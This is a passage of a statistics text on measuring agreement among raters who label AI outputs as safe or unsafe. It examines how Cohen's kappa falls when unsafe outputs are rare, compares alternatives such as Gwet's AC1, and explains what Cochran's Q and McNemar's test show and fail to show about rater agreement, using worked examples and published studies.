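To see how much rarity alone lowers kappa, we can keep the raters fixed and change only what they rate. Let π be the true base rate, Se the raters' sensitivity (the share of truly unsafe outputs that a rater flags) and Sp their specificity (the share of truly safe outputs that a rater passes). Suppose that both raters have the same sensitivity and specificity, and that their errors are independent given the truth. For example, if one rater wrongly flags a safe output, the other is no more likely to flag it too.

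Each rater then flags a share of outputs

p = π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp),

where the first part is correct flags and the second is false ones. Both raters flag the same output with probability

π × Se² + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)².

Two coins with flag rate p would do so with probability p². Subtracting p² from the previous line leaves

π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)²,

which is how much more often the raters flag together than coins would. The most this excess could be is p − p², or p(1 − p), which the raters would reach if each of them repeated every one of the other's flags. Because the two flag rates are equal, agreement on passes exceeds chance by the same amount as agreement on flags, so the ratio of the actual excess to the largest possible one is kappa:

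kappa = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)² / [p(1 − p)].

The term Se + Sp − 1 is the gap between how often a rater flags unsafe outputs and how often the same rater flags safe ones. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a coin. The term π(1 − π) is largest when half of the outputs are unsafe and approaches zero as unsafe outputs disappear. The flag rate p does not disappear with them, because false flags continue, so kappa goes to zero even for good raters. (Gwet derived a version of this formula in 2008 for raters whose sensitivity equals their specificity.)

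Two raters who each flag 90% of unsafe outputs and pass 95% of safe ones would get the following results on three sets of outputs.

| True base rate | Flag rate | Percent agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Single flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 95% |
| 5% | 9.25% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 49% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 90% | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 15% |

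Giving the same two raters safer outputs to read lowers their kappa from "substantial" to "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale, even though their percent agreement rises a little.

### The case that this is a fault

One side argues that a reliability coefficient should describe the raters, who do not change when the base rate does. Gwet made this argument in 2002 using raters with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, who agree on 82% of subjects at every base rate. Their kappa is 0.64 when half of the subjects have the trait, 0.25 when 5% do, 0.07 when 1% do, and 0 when none do. Gwet considers it common sense that raters who are right nine times out of ten about both kinds of subject should get a high coefficient, whichever kind is more common. AC1 meets this requirement, rising from 0.64 when half of the subjects have the trait to 0.78 when none do.

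Gwet's 2008 paper gives a more extreme example. Two raters label 125 people, both choosing the common label for 118 and disagreeing on the other 7. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive and would expect the raters to be highly reliable. He attributes the mistake to the chance term, which treats all 118 matches as potential luck.

*The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) points out that a kappa from one group of patients does not show how reproducible a diagnosis is in general, and asks researchers to always publish the original results with it. AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* argues that the paradoxes can prevent researchers from calculating in advance how many subjects a study needs.

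Critics of kappa disagree about what should replace it. Feinstein and Cicchetti wanted two numbers, positive agreement and negative agreement. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* also recommends these as the most informative figures for a doctor. Byrt and colleagues proposed PABAK, and Gwet proposed AC1.

Several comparisons of agreement coefficients have favoured AC1. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2023) computed a range of coefficients on all 1,028,789 possible 2×2 tables with between 1 and 68 items. It concludes that only AC1 and Holley and Guilford's G, which is the same as PABAK when there are two labels, truly measure agreement. On this analysis, kappa measures association, meaning whether a flag from one rater makes a flag from the other more likely. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022) in which AC1 often varied less from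 sample to sample than several versions of kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala compared coefficients on 14 invented tables and found that AC1 and Bangdiwala's own B-statistic were less sensitive to rare labels than kappa. They recommend the B-statistic. It is the sum of the squared counts of joint flags and joint passes, divided by the sum of the products of the two raters' totals for each label.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat it as an advantage that AC1 and the B-statistic stay close to percent agreement when nearly all items fall into one cell of the table. By that standard, no coefficient could do better than percent agreement itself, yet researchers began correcting percent agreement because it is high in those tables. Low variation between samples is also limited evidence for a coefficient, because one with a narrow possible range will be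 stable whatever the raters do. At a flag rate of 5%, where percent agreement cannot fall below 90%, AC1 can only lie between 0.89 and 1.

### The case that kappa is right to fall

The last column of the table above is the best argument that low kappa is not a fault. When half of the outputs are unsafe, a flag from either rater is correct 95% of the time. At a base rate of 5% it is correct 49% of the time, and at 1% only 15%. Among 1,000 outputs with a base rate of 1%, each rater flags 9 of the 10 unsafe outputs but also about 50 of the 990 safe ones. The raters are equally skilled at all three base rates, but at 1%, if a developer retrains a model on one rater's flags, more than five in six of those flags are wrong. Kappa falls from 0.72 to 0.13 over the same three rows, while AC1 rises from 0.73 to 0.89.

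Kappa also has an older meaning, as a measure of reliability, that makes its fall unsurprising. The numerator of the formula above is the variance that comes from raters flagging unsafe outputs more often than safe ones, and the denominator is the total variance of a label. Kappa is therefore the share of the variation in labels that comes from the outputs, and the rest is noise from the raters. Psychologists define the reliability of a test as this kind of share, and Kraemer analysed kappa in that sense in 1979. Reliability depends on how much the people taking the test differ. Bathroom scales accurate to the nearest kilogram will rank adults by weight quite well but newborn babies very badly, because newborns' weights differ much less. A kappa of 0.13 therefore describes these raters on these outputs, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for other raters or outputs.

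In 2005, Vach published *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that critics have exaggerated kappa's problems, which arise partly because any reasonable measure must depend on the prevalence as well as the agreement rate.

Positive agreement supports this, since for the two raters in the table it falls from 0.86 at a base rate of 50% to 0.46 at 5% and 0.18 at 1%. This part of Feinstein and Cicchetti's remedy therefore falls almost as steeply as kappa. The other part, negative agreement, is 0.95 in the last row, which shows that the low agreement is confined to the flags.

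In *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, Thompson and Walter also examined how mislabelling weakens the odds ratio, which epidemiologists use to express how strongly an exposure is associated with a disease. They concluded that, under certain circumstances, kappa can indicate how well the labels preserve such a relationship. Mislabelling can also hide a difference between two AI models. Suppose that 1% of an old model's outputs are unsafe and 2% of a new one's. A rater from the table would flag 5.85% of the first and 6.70% of the second, so a doubling of the unsafe share would look like a rise of about 15%. If the unsafe share had doubled from 25% to 50%, the rater's flag rate would have gone from 26% to 47.5%, a rise that would be easy to notice. Thompson and Walter caution that the errors of two raters may not be independent. If raters make the same mistakes, kappa will be higher than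 the formula predicts, even though the labels are no more accurate.

Vach and Gerke direct most of their criticism at AC1. Its chance term, 2p(1 − p), is also the probability that two raters who flag independently at rate p will disagree, and they find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement. In one of their examples, two raters each give the rarer label to 10% of items, but never to the same item. The raters agree on 80% of items, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

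On Landis and Koch's scale 0.76 would be "substantial" agreement, and researchers do use that scale for AC1. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) used it in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, and according to Vach and Gerke many others followed. AC1 also became more popular, with citations of Gwet's 2008 paper rising from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021. A letter to a medical journal criticised researchers for using kappa when they could have used AC1. Vach and Gerke call this kind of pressure to use AC1 an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists AC1's lower sensitivity to prevalence as an advantage but agrees that its values are not comparable with kappa's and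 need a different scale. Vach and Gerke do not rule out a separate role for AC1 if someone develops such a scale.

Raters A and B in the running example illustrate a limit to the defence of kappa. Each flags 40 of 1,000 outputs, they flag 25 together, and their kappa is 0.609. One explanation is that 64 outputs are unsafe and each rater misses 37.5% of them but never flags a safe one. Another is that only 25 outputs are unsafe and each rater catches them all, along with about 15 safe ones. Both explanations fit the formula and produce the same table, but every flag is correct under the first and only 62% are under the second. Kappa measures how noisy the labels are, but it can't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. To do that, researchers need to know whether at least some of the outputs are truly safe or unsafe.

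### The remedies on coins and on doctors

A coefficient that corrects for chance should presumably give a low score to raters who label at random. If two raters each flag 5% of outputs at random, they agree on 90.5% of them. Their kappa is 0, but their PABAK is 0.81, their AC1 is 0.895 and their B-statistic is 0.90. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, point out that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5, even if some of the raters classify completely at random. In this example, chance alone produces 90.5% agreement.

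In a simulation by Menzner and Leidner with a base rate of 20%, AC1 separated random raters from careful ones less clearly than a coefficient built like Fleiss's kappa did. Raters who labelled at random had an average AC1 of 0.53, and raters who were right 90% of the time averaged 0.71. The corresponding values of the kappa-like coefficient were −0.01 and 0.52. A reader who saw only an AC1 of 0.6 would have trouble telling which kind of rater had produced it.

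Real people produced almost exactly the coins' table in a study of medical answers. *BANTMEDQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models answer medical questions from Bangladesh. It uses 2,000 questions that members of the public had posted in Facebook groups, and ten general practitioners wrote reference answers for marking the AI answers. Two doctors other than its author then rated each reference answer as adequate or inadequate, without knowing who had written it. These ratings concern answers by doctors, not by AI models. An "inadequate" rating corresponds to a flag.

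| | Both passed | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged | Both flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from coins with a 5% flag rate | 1,805 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| The doctors | 1,804 | 96 | 96 | 4 |

The doctors agreed on 90.4% of the answers. Kappa was −0.011, PABAK was 0.808 and AC1 was 0.894.

In their main text, Ahmed and colleagues describe kappa as uninformative when one label is this common, and give AC1 as the stable figure. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they write "We do not claim high chance-corrected agreement" and acknowledge that kappa can't distinguish the doctors' agreement from chance. They also defend the data set on the grounds that an answer stayed in only if both doctors passed it, so disagreement could only remove answers.

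The caution in the appendix is right, and "uninformative" is too strong. The 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.050 to 0.029, which is narrow enough to rule a good deal out. Suppose the doctors were as accurate as the raters in the earlier table. Then a kappa of at most 0.029 means that no more than about 4 of the 2,000 answers were inadequate. Or suppose that 5% of the answers were inadequate, as the flag rate might suggest. Then each doctor caught at most about a fifth of them, and at least 60 of the 100 bad answers survived the check. (Both calculations assume that the two doctors were equally accurate and that their errors were independent.)

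In both cases the flags do little to identify inadequate answers. If almost every answer was adequate, then almost all of the 192 answers that Ahmed and colleagues discarded after a single flag were fine. If 5% were inadequate, the discarded answers were only slightly worse than the ones that stayed. The cases differ in the implied quality of the 1,804 answers that both doctors passed, which make up the data set. AC1 does not distinguish the two cases either. At this flag rate it could not have fallen below 0.89, so the doctors' 0.894 is close to the minimum.

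The paper's second set of ratings does concern AI outputs. The questions were in Bangla written in Roman letters, and a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, rewrote them in standard Bangla or English. Two people then checked whether 500 of the rewrites kept the original meaning. Both passed 490, each flagged 5 that the other passed, and they flagged none in common. Agreement was 98.0%, AC1 was 0.980 and kappa was −0.010.

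In this case, the ratings contain too little information to show how well the two people agree on what to flag. Two people who each flag 5 items out of 500 at random would almost never flag the same one, so chance predicts no shared flags. But that result would not be very surprising from somewhat better raters either. If each of the first person's flags had a 20% chance of being repeated by the second (a kappa of about 0.19), there would still be no shared flags a third of the time. The published confidence interval for kappa, from −0.016 to −0.004, is therefore much too narrow. Formulas for such intervals assume large samples, and ten flags are too few, however many items passed. Ahmed and colleagues sensibly base their conclusion on the 98.0% of rewritten versions that both people passed. That figure is reassuring if the two people would have noticed a change of meaning, but the ratings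 don't show whether they would have.

### What would settle the question

Gwet would probably reply that raters who share a default may both be right. General practitioners had written the reference answers to questions within their own competence. It would be odd if many were wrong, and two doctors who passed nearly all of them may have read each one carefully. A kappa of zero is consistent with this, because the formula gives zero whenever no answer is unsafe, however skilled the raters are. Even in the last row of the earlier table, where kappa is 0.13, about 95% of each rater's labels are correct.

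But that 95% is less impressive than it looks. If the base rate of unsafe outputs is 1%, someone who passed every output without reading it would be right 99% of the time. Raters may share a default of "safe" because they read carefully or because they know outputs are usually safe, and they give the same passes either way.

Researchers could tell the two apart by asking raters to mark the outputs they were unsure about. Gwet noted in 2008 that true reliability would be easy to calculate if we knew which labels were guesses. Under Gwet's model, all of the mistaken flags would be on outputs that raters had marked as unsure. Raters who flag at random have no particular reason to be unsure about the outputs they flag by mistake.

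It would also help to have the same people relabel the same outputs once they have forgotten their first answers. A rater who flags 5% of outputs at random will repeat about 5% of those flags. A rater who can classify most outputs but tosses a coin on a few hard ones will repeat about half, if the same outputs are still hard the second time.

Neither method shows whether the passes are correct, since raters can be confident and consistent but still wrong. The most direct test is to include some outputs already known to be unsafe, without telling the raters which ones. On average, a rater who flags 5% of outputs at random will catch one out of 20, and a rater with a sensitivity of 0.90 will catch 18. If Ahmed and colleagues had hidden 20 wrong answers among their 2,000, they would have known whether a pass from their doctors was evidence that an answer was right.

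## What does Cochran's Q test?

Kappa and AC1 measure how much raters agree, whereas Cochran's Q is a significance test that produces a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one in the data. William Cochran published the test in 1950 for matched yes/no data, in which researchers try every subject under every condition and record a yes or a no each time. SimFIT's *cochran q test* works through a textbook example in which the subjects are people, the conditions are five types of clothing, and a yes means that mosquitoes attacked. Q is 6.9 and the p-value is 0.14, so the data do not show that clothing makes a difference.

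Safety labels have the same form, since every rater gives every output a 1 or a 0. In the mosquito study, the researcher clearly wants to compare types of clothing, but a table of safety labels can be used to compare either raters or outputs. Using Q to compare raters tests whether they flag equally often, and a significant result is a warning. Using it to compare outputs tests whether flags are concentrated on the same outputs, and a significant result is a good sign.

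### The formula and the shuffle behind it

Put whatever is to be compared in the columns. Let k be the number of columns, C the number of 1s in a column, C̄ the average of these column totals, and R the number of 1s in a row. Then

Q = k(k − 1) Σ(C − C̄)² / (k ΣR − ΣR²).

The numerator grows as the column totals move apart. Researchers compare Q with the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

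The denominator comes from the null hypothesis, which is easiest to picture as a shuffle. Take one row at a time, keep its number of 1s, and drop them into randomly chosen columns. A row with R 1s then has a 1 in any given column with probability R/k, and the variance of that entry is R(k − R)/k². Adding these variances over the rows gives the variance of one column total. Multiplying by k gives the sum of squared deviations that shuffling should produce on average, which is (k ΣR − ΣR²)/k. So the formula is the same as

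Q = (k − 1) × (observed sum of squared deviations) / (sum expected from shuffling),

and shuffled tables have an average Q of exactly k − 1.

For a small table, a computer can calculate how often shuffling would produce a Q at least as large as the observed one. Genstat's *Cochran's Q Test* offers this exact probability because the chi-squared approximation may be inaccurate when there are few subjects or samples.

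Shuffling assumes that the raters are interchangeable, which is slightly stronger than assuming equal column totals. If two raters have similar tastes and a third has different tastes, all three could flag equally often in the long run without being interchangeable. *Note on Cochran's Q-Test for the Comparison of Correlated Proportions* (1973) shows that Q can reject too often in such cases.

### Q across raters

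In the running example, the three columns are A, B and C, and the 1,000 rows are the outputs. The column totals are 40, 40 and 70, with an average of 50, so the squared deviations are 100, 100 and 400, which add up to 600. Of the rows, 60 contain one flag, 15 contain two and 20 contain three. ΣR is therefore 150, and ΣR² is 60 × 1 + 15 × 4 + 20 × 9 = 300. This gives

Q = 3 × 2 × 600 / (3 × 150 − 300) = 3,600 / 150 = 24.

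With 2 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.000006. Shuffling the flags within each output would give a sum of squared deviations of about 50, and the observed sum is twelve times that.

The cause is C, who flags outputs more often than A and B. Q shows that the raters are not interchangeable, so an output's label depends partly on who rates it, but Q is not evidence that C is the one who is wrong.

Differences like this occur in real evaluations. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had five people judge whether an AI system's outputs kept to the scope of the task. One marked 1 of 30 outputs as below target, and another marked 13. The paper attributes the disagreement to different readings of the rubric. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models used as raters received identical instructions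 for labelling medical answers but still applied the labels at significantly different rates. One model, Llama, applied two of the three labels to nearly every answer.

### McNemar's test and the search for the odd rater out

A significant Q means that at least one column differs from the others, but *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that it does not identify which. With three raters and totals of 40, 40 and 70, the third rater clearly differs, but with ten raters the difference might be harder to locate. The usual next step is to test the raters two at a time.

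Cochran's Q for two columns is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar had published in 1947. Let b be the number of outputs that only the first rater flagged and c the number that only the second flagged. The two column totals differ by b − c, so the numerator of Q becomes (b − c)². Each output on which the two disagree adds 1 to the denominator, and every other output adds 0. The result is

Q = (b − c)² / (b + c), on 1 degree of freedom.

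Comparing the raters in pairs shows that the difference is between C and the other two. A flagged 15 outputs that C passed, and C flagged 45 that A passed, so Q is 30² / 60 = 15 and p is about 0.0001. The figures for B and C are the same. A and B each flagged 15 outputs that the other passed, so their Q is 0.

The same test works on the drug-discovery evaluation, although the paper gives only the totals for its most lenient and strictest annotators, who flagged 1 and 13 outputs. If the strict annotator also flagged the lenient annotator's one output, the two differed on 12 outputs, always in the same direction, and Q is 12.0. If not, they differed on 14, with 13 in one direction, and Q is 10.3. These are the two most extreme of five annotators, so a fair test has to multiply the p-value by ten, the number of pairs that could have been chosen. The result is still below 0.02 in both cases.

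That multiplication is the Bonferroni correction. Some such correction is standard, because anyone who runs enough pairwise tests will find a significant one by chance. RVAideMemoire's *Cochran's Q test*, a function for the statistical language R, runs the pairwise tests only if Q is significant and then adjusts their p-values. Sometimes Q is significant but none of the corrected pairwise tests are. *Enhancing medical education with AI* compared seven language models on radiology questions, with the models as columns and a 1 for a correct answer. Q was 13.58 on 6 degrees of freedom (p = 0.035). Seven models make 21 pairs, so a pair needed a p-value of 0.0024 or less to be significant, and the lowest was 0.011. The paper sensibly names no winner. A similar result for seven raters would be a reason to review the instructions with all of them, since it would give no good grounds for singling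 anyone out.

### Why Q across raters cannot measure agreement

A non-significant Q across raters doesn't show that the raters agree, although people sometimes read it that way. Outputs on which all the raters agree have no effect on the value of Q.

An output that nobody flagged has R = 0, and one that all k raters flagged has R = k. In both cases the row adds kR − R² = 0 to the denominator. It also leaves the numerator unchanged because it adds the same amount to every column total and to their average. Tate and Brown (1970) wrote in *Note on the Cochran Q test* that failing to recognise this was the most common mistake in other presentations of the test. In the mosquito study, SimFIT removes one row because it is all 0s or all 1s, and a person who was bitten in every outfit, or in none, provides no evidence about which outfit is best.

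In the running example, Q is 24 and depends only on the 75 outputs, out of 1,000, on which the raters split. Removing the other 925 would lower percent agreement from 95.0% to 33.3%, the lowest possible figure for three raters. Adding 99,000 outputs that everybody passes to the original 1,000 would raise it to 99.95%. Neither change would affect Q.

Raters who flag at random will usually pass the test as long as they flag equally often. If A, B and C each flagged every output with 5% probability, Q would be significant at the 5% level in only about one study in 20, because the null hypothesis would be true. Raters can even pass without agreeing on a single flag. If each of the three flags 50 outputs and no output gets more than one flag, the column totals are equal, so Q is 0 and p is 1.

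The two doctors who checked the reference answers in *BANTMEDQA* came close to this. Each flagged 96 answers that the other passed, so McNemar's statistic is 0, its best possible value, even though their flags coincided no more often than expected by chance. *Rating experiments in forestry* (Pommerening, Pallarés Ramos and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar result from a forest in northern Italy, where Spinelli and colleagues had people from different professions mark trees for felling. The professions did not differ significantly in how they marked, but people disagreed substantially about which trees to mark. Pommerening and colleagues tried Cochran's Q as an alternative to Fleiss's kappa on their own data from 36 tree-marking experiments in Britain, and concluded that Q was not useful for evaluating agreement.

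Conversely, a significant Q across raters does not prove poor agreement. If A and B flagged the same 40 outputs, and C flagged those 40 and 10 more, Q would be 20 and p about 0.00005. Yet percent agreement would be 99.3%, and when one rater flagged an output, another would have flagged it too 92% of the time. C would be measurably stricter than the others while agreeing with them on nearly every output.

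When flags are rare, a non-significant result is even weaker evidence that raters flag at the same rate. In the running example, the developer released a safer model, and every kind of flagged output became one-fifth as common. A and B then flagged 8 outputs each, and C flagged 14. C still flagged 75% more outputs than either of the others, but Q fell to 4.8, one-fifth of its old value, and p rose to 0.09. A company that checked its raters with this test would have detected C's higher flag rate on the old model but missed it on the new one.

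If the raters agree on everything, the formula becomes 0/0. IMSL, a library of numerical software, returns "not a number" for Q and a p-value of 1 when a table contains only 0s or only 1s. This convention is reasonable as long as nobody treats the p-value of 1 as evidence that the labels are good.

### Q across outputs

If we turn the table on its side, the three rows are raters and the 1,000 columns are outputs. Each column total is the number of raters who flagged that output. The shuffle now keeps each rater's number of flags the same but assigns the flags to randomly chosen outputs.

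Passonneau and Litman used the test this way in *Intention-Based Segmentation*, the 1993 study whose majority measure Carletta criticised. They asked people to read transcripts of someone retelling a film and mark each point where the speaker finished one task and began another. Seven people marked each of the 20 transcripts. In one transcript, a reader put boundaries at 8 of the 96 possible places. There are about 130 billion ways to choose 8 places out of 96, and under the null hypothesis all of them are equally likely. If the other readers also placed their boundaries at random, five or more people should very rarely mark the same place. Such agreement was not rare, and the p-values for the 20 transcripts were all below about 0.0000001.

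For the running example, the row totals are 40, 40 and 70, so ΣR is 150 and ΣR² is 1,600 + 1,600 + 4,900 = 8,100. The average column total is 0.15. The squared deviations from it add up to 277.5, and

Q = 1,000 × 999 × 277.5 / (1,000 × 150 − 8,100) ≈ 1,954.

Q has 999 degrees of freedom here, so the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 1,074. The column totals show where the excess comes from.

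| Raters who flagged the output | Outputs expected from shuffling | Outputs in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 857.1 | 905 |
| One | 135.9 | 60 |
| Two | 6.9 | 15 |
| Three | 0.1 | 20 |

Shuffling would put all three flags on the same output about once in every nine studies of this size, but the raters did so 20 times in a single study. Those 20 outputs are only 2% of the total but contribute 58% of the sum of squared deviations (162 of 277.5). Passonneau and Litman found the same pattern in their transcripts when they split Q by column total. The part from places marked by at least four of the seven readers was significant in every transcript, while the part from places marked by three was sometimes not.

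Three rows are too few to trust the chi-squared distribution for an exact p-value, but the conclusion does not depend on one. Each pair of raters has 25 flagged outputs in common, for a total of 75 across the three pairs. Shuffling the flags would give a total of about 7, with a standard deviation of about 2.5.

So A, B and C flag the same outputs far more often than they would by chance. A significant Q across outputs does not show how strong this consensus is, since Q can be significant when kappa is low. Raters who share a prejudice will also produce a significant Q as readily as raters who are right.

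Both tests are significant in the running example, and the results are compatible. The raters respond to something in the outputs, and C flags more of them than the other raters do. Each test holds fixed what the other tests for, as the table below shows.

| | Q across raters | Q across outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 3 raters | 1,000 outputs |
| Rows | 1,000 outputs | 3 raters |
| What the shuffle keeps fixed | How many flags each output received | How many flags each rater made |
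| Rows that drop out | Outputs with a unanimous label | Raters who flagged everything or nothing |
| Q and degrees of freedom | 24 on 2 | 1,954 on 999 |
| A significant result means | Raters flag at different rates | Flags gather on the same outputs |

A paper that reports only "Cochran's Q, p < 0.001" for its raters could therefore be reporting a problem or a success. The degrees of freedom usually show which, because they are one less than the number of raters or outputs, whichever the test compared.

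### Missing labels

Both versions need a complete table. Some programs, such as AnalystSoft's *Cochran's Q Test*, delete every row with a gap. For Q across raters, each row is an output, so a gap removes one output, which usually matters little in a large study. For Q across outputs, each row is a rater, so if C skipped a single output out of 1,000, the program would delete C's other 999 labels.

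Two families of tests can use incomplete rows. *The Skillings–Mack test (Friedman test when there are missing data)* (Chatfield and Mander, 2009) describes one that works for almost any pattern of missing data. Friedman's test compares ranks, and Cochran's Q is the version for data with only two values. Best et al. (2006) handle incomplete rows similarly with Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistics, a broader family that includes several well-known tests as special cases.

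The Skillings–Mack test requires labels to be missing either by design, as when a researcher assigns each rater only some of the outputs, or completely at random. Raters who skip outputs because they are hard or upsetting violate this condition, and even a few missing labels can change the result. Suppose C had left blank 30 of the 40 outputs that C alone flagged. Only 1% of the 3,000 labels would be missing, but deleting those outputs would leave each rater with 40 flags and reduce Q across raters from 24 to 0. The Skillings–Mack test would not recover the difference, because the remaining labels on those 30 outputs are passes from both A and B.

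### Other comparisons and other Qs

In papers about AI safety, the columns are often something other than raters or outputs, such as versions of a model. *RefusalBench* (2026), which studies how language models respond to prompts about biological research, gives the same prompts to several versions of a model and uses Q to test whether the versions refuse equally often. Each prompt is a row and each version is a column. A significant result means that the versions refuse at different rates, and is not evidence about the people who labelled the responses.

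Medical studies of chatbots may report both kinds of comparison in one paragraph. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* had three raters judge whether five chatbots' answers about a bladder condition were safe. It measured agreement among the raters with Fleiss's kappa and compared the chatbots with Cochran's Q. It also reported an effect size for Q, which is Q divided by n(k − 1), where n is the number of rows. Unanimous rows do lower this figure, because they count towards n. In the running example, the effect size for Q across raters is 24 / 2,000 = 0.012, but without the 925 unanimous outputs it would be 24 / 150 = 0.16. A tiny effect size may therefore mean only that almost every answer was judged safe. McNemar's test uses only the rows where two chatbots differ, so it can't be calculated when they never do, and *Large language models as sources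 of diabetic retinopathy patient education* reports such comparisons as not applicable.

Other tests are also named after Cochran. Cochran's C test, for example, checks whether one group's variance is suspiciously large compared with the others'. It is for measurements on a continuous scale, not for ratings that are either flag or pass. A laboratory manager might use it to find an instrument that gives erratic readings.

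The Q in meta-analysis is easier to confuse with this one, since it is also called Cochran's Q and is also compared with chi-squared on k − 1 degrees of freedom, though k there is the number of studies. To calculate it, the researcher squares the difference between each study's result and the pooled result, divides by the variance of that study's result, and adds up the answers. A significant Q means that the studies differ by more than sampling error would explain, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* includes a test of the same form for whether kappa is equal across several groups of subjects, which a researcher might use to see whether raters agree as well on Spanish outputs as on English ones. Its label for that statistic is also Q, but with a different subscript from the Q for Cochran's test of matched yes/no data.

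## Does a significant Q mean that the raters agree well enough?

Q across outputs is significant in the running example. It was also significant in all 20 transcripts that Passonneau and Litman gave their readers in 1993, and they took this as evidence that untrained people can reliably divide a story into segments. Carletta objected in 1996 that the test shows only that the readers were not marking at random. The objection is correct, and a formula connecting Q to kappa shows how little agreement a significant Q requires.

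### The study that started the argument

Each transcript had seven readers, all psychology students or volunteers who had answered notices on electronic bulletin boards. They could put a boundary only between two phrases, and an average transcript had about 100 such places.

On average, 89% of the readers' decisions matched the majority's, ranging from 82% to 92% across the transcripts. The figure was 91% at places where most readers saw no boundary and 73% where most saw one.

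Passonneau and Litman wanted more evidence than the 89%. They wrote that percent agreement is hard to interpret by itself, because even a figure below 90% could be meaningful if it would rarely occur by chance. They needed to know how probable their results would be if people marked at random, and Julia Hirschberg, who had run a similar study, suggested Cochran's test.

They also warned that total agreement could have been very high even if their readers had never agreed on a single boundary. The readers put boundaries at only 16% of the possible places, so agreement about non-boundaries largely determined the total. Seven readers who each marked 16% of places at random would match the majority about 84% of the time, only five points less often than the real readers did. The warning applies equally to safety labels.

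Q across outputs (here, across places in a transcript) accounts for how rare boundaries are. Its largest p-value in the 20 transcripts was about one in ten million.

Carletta accepted this result and called it "reassuring, but no guarantee of reliability". Carletta thought it more important to ask how far the labels were from random and whether they were too noisy for their intended use. A p-value shows neither, and Carletta recommended kappa because its scale measures how much agreement there is.

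### The link between Q and kappa

Q and kappa are more closely related than this exchange suggests. Suppose n raters label N outputs. The labels of a rater with flag rate p have variance p(1 − p). The covariance of two raters' labels is the share of outputs that both flag, minus the product of their flag rates, which is the share they would be expected to both flag if they labeled independently.

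Q across outputs is N − 1 times the observed variation in how many flags each output receives, divided by the variation that shuffling would produce on average. The number of flags on an output is a sum of n labels, and the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair:

observed variation = n × (mean variance) + n(n − 1) × (mean covariance).

Shuffling each rater's flags separately breaks any connection between raters, so the covariances average zero and only the first term remains. Dividing one by the other gives

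Q = (N − 1)[1 + (n − 1)r],

where r is the mean covariance between raters divided by their mean variance. If all the raters flag equally often, r is exactly Fleiss's kappa. If their flag rates differ and they agree more than chance predicts, r is a little higher, because Fleiss's kappa counts a difference in strictness as disagreement and r does not.

In the running example, the mean covariance is 0.0226 and the mean variance is 0.0473, so r is 0.478. Fleiss's kappa is 0.474. The formula gives Q = 999 × (1 + 2 × 0.478), or about 1,954, as before.

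The formula can also be used to calculate r from Q, the number of outputs and the number of raters, even if a paper does not report kappa. Passonneau and Litman, in *Discourse Segmentation by Human and Automated Means* (1997), print a small part of one transcript's table, covering seven readers and 11 places. Six readers marked a boundary at one place, five at another and one at each of two others, and nobody marked the remaining seven places. Q for this part is 44.4 on 10 degrees of freedom. Dividing by 10, subtracting 1 and dividing by 6 gives an r of 0.57.

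The same calculation quantifies Carletta's objection. With seven readers and 100 places, an r of just over 0.15 is enough for a p-value of one in ten million. Landis and Koch called a kappa of that size "slight" agreement. The seven readers may well have agreed much better than this, but no one could tell from the p-values in the 1993 paper.

### Why weak agreement becomes significant

If r stays the same as a study adds outputs, Q exceeds its expected value of N − 1 by (N − 1)(n − 1)r, which is proportional to the number of outputs. The random variation in Q grows only with the square root of that number, so any positive r eventually becomes significant. The table shows this for three raters whose kappa is always 0.05.

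| Outputs | Q | Degrees of freedom | p (chi-squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109 | 99 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 329 | 299 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 999 | 0.015 |
| 3,000 | 3,299 | 2,999 | 0.00009 |
| 10,000 | 10,999 | 9,999 | less than 0.00000000001 |

The raters in the last row are no better than those in the first. If each rater flags 5% of outputs, any two of them agree on 91% of outputs, and when one flags an output, the other also flags it about one time in ten.

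Raters can reach this level with very little skill. Suppose that half of the outputs are recipes and spreadsheet formulas, which everybody recognises as harmless, and that the raters have no idea how to judge the other half, so each flags 10% of it at random. Each rater then flags 5% of all outputs. Two raters flag 0.5% of outputs in common, compared with 0.25% if each had flagged 5% of all outputs at random, and kappa is 0.053. With 1,000 outputs, a typical Q would be about 1,104, and p would be about 0.01. This result is correct, since the raters do recognise the harmless half, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know which of the difficult outputs are unsafe.

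Adding raters has a similar effect, because r is multiplied by n − 1. With a kappa of 0.05, three raters need about 560 outputs for Q to be significant at the 5% level, and seven raters need fewer than 70.

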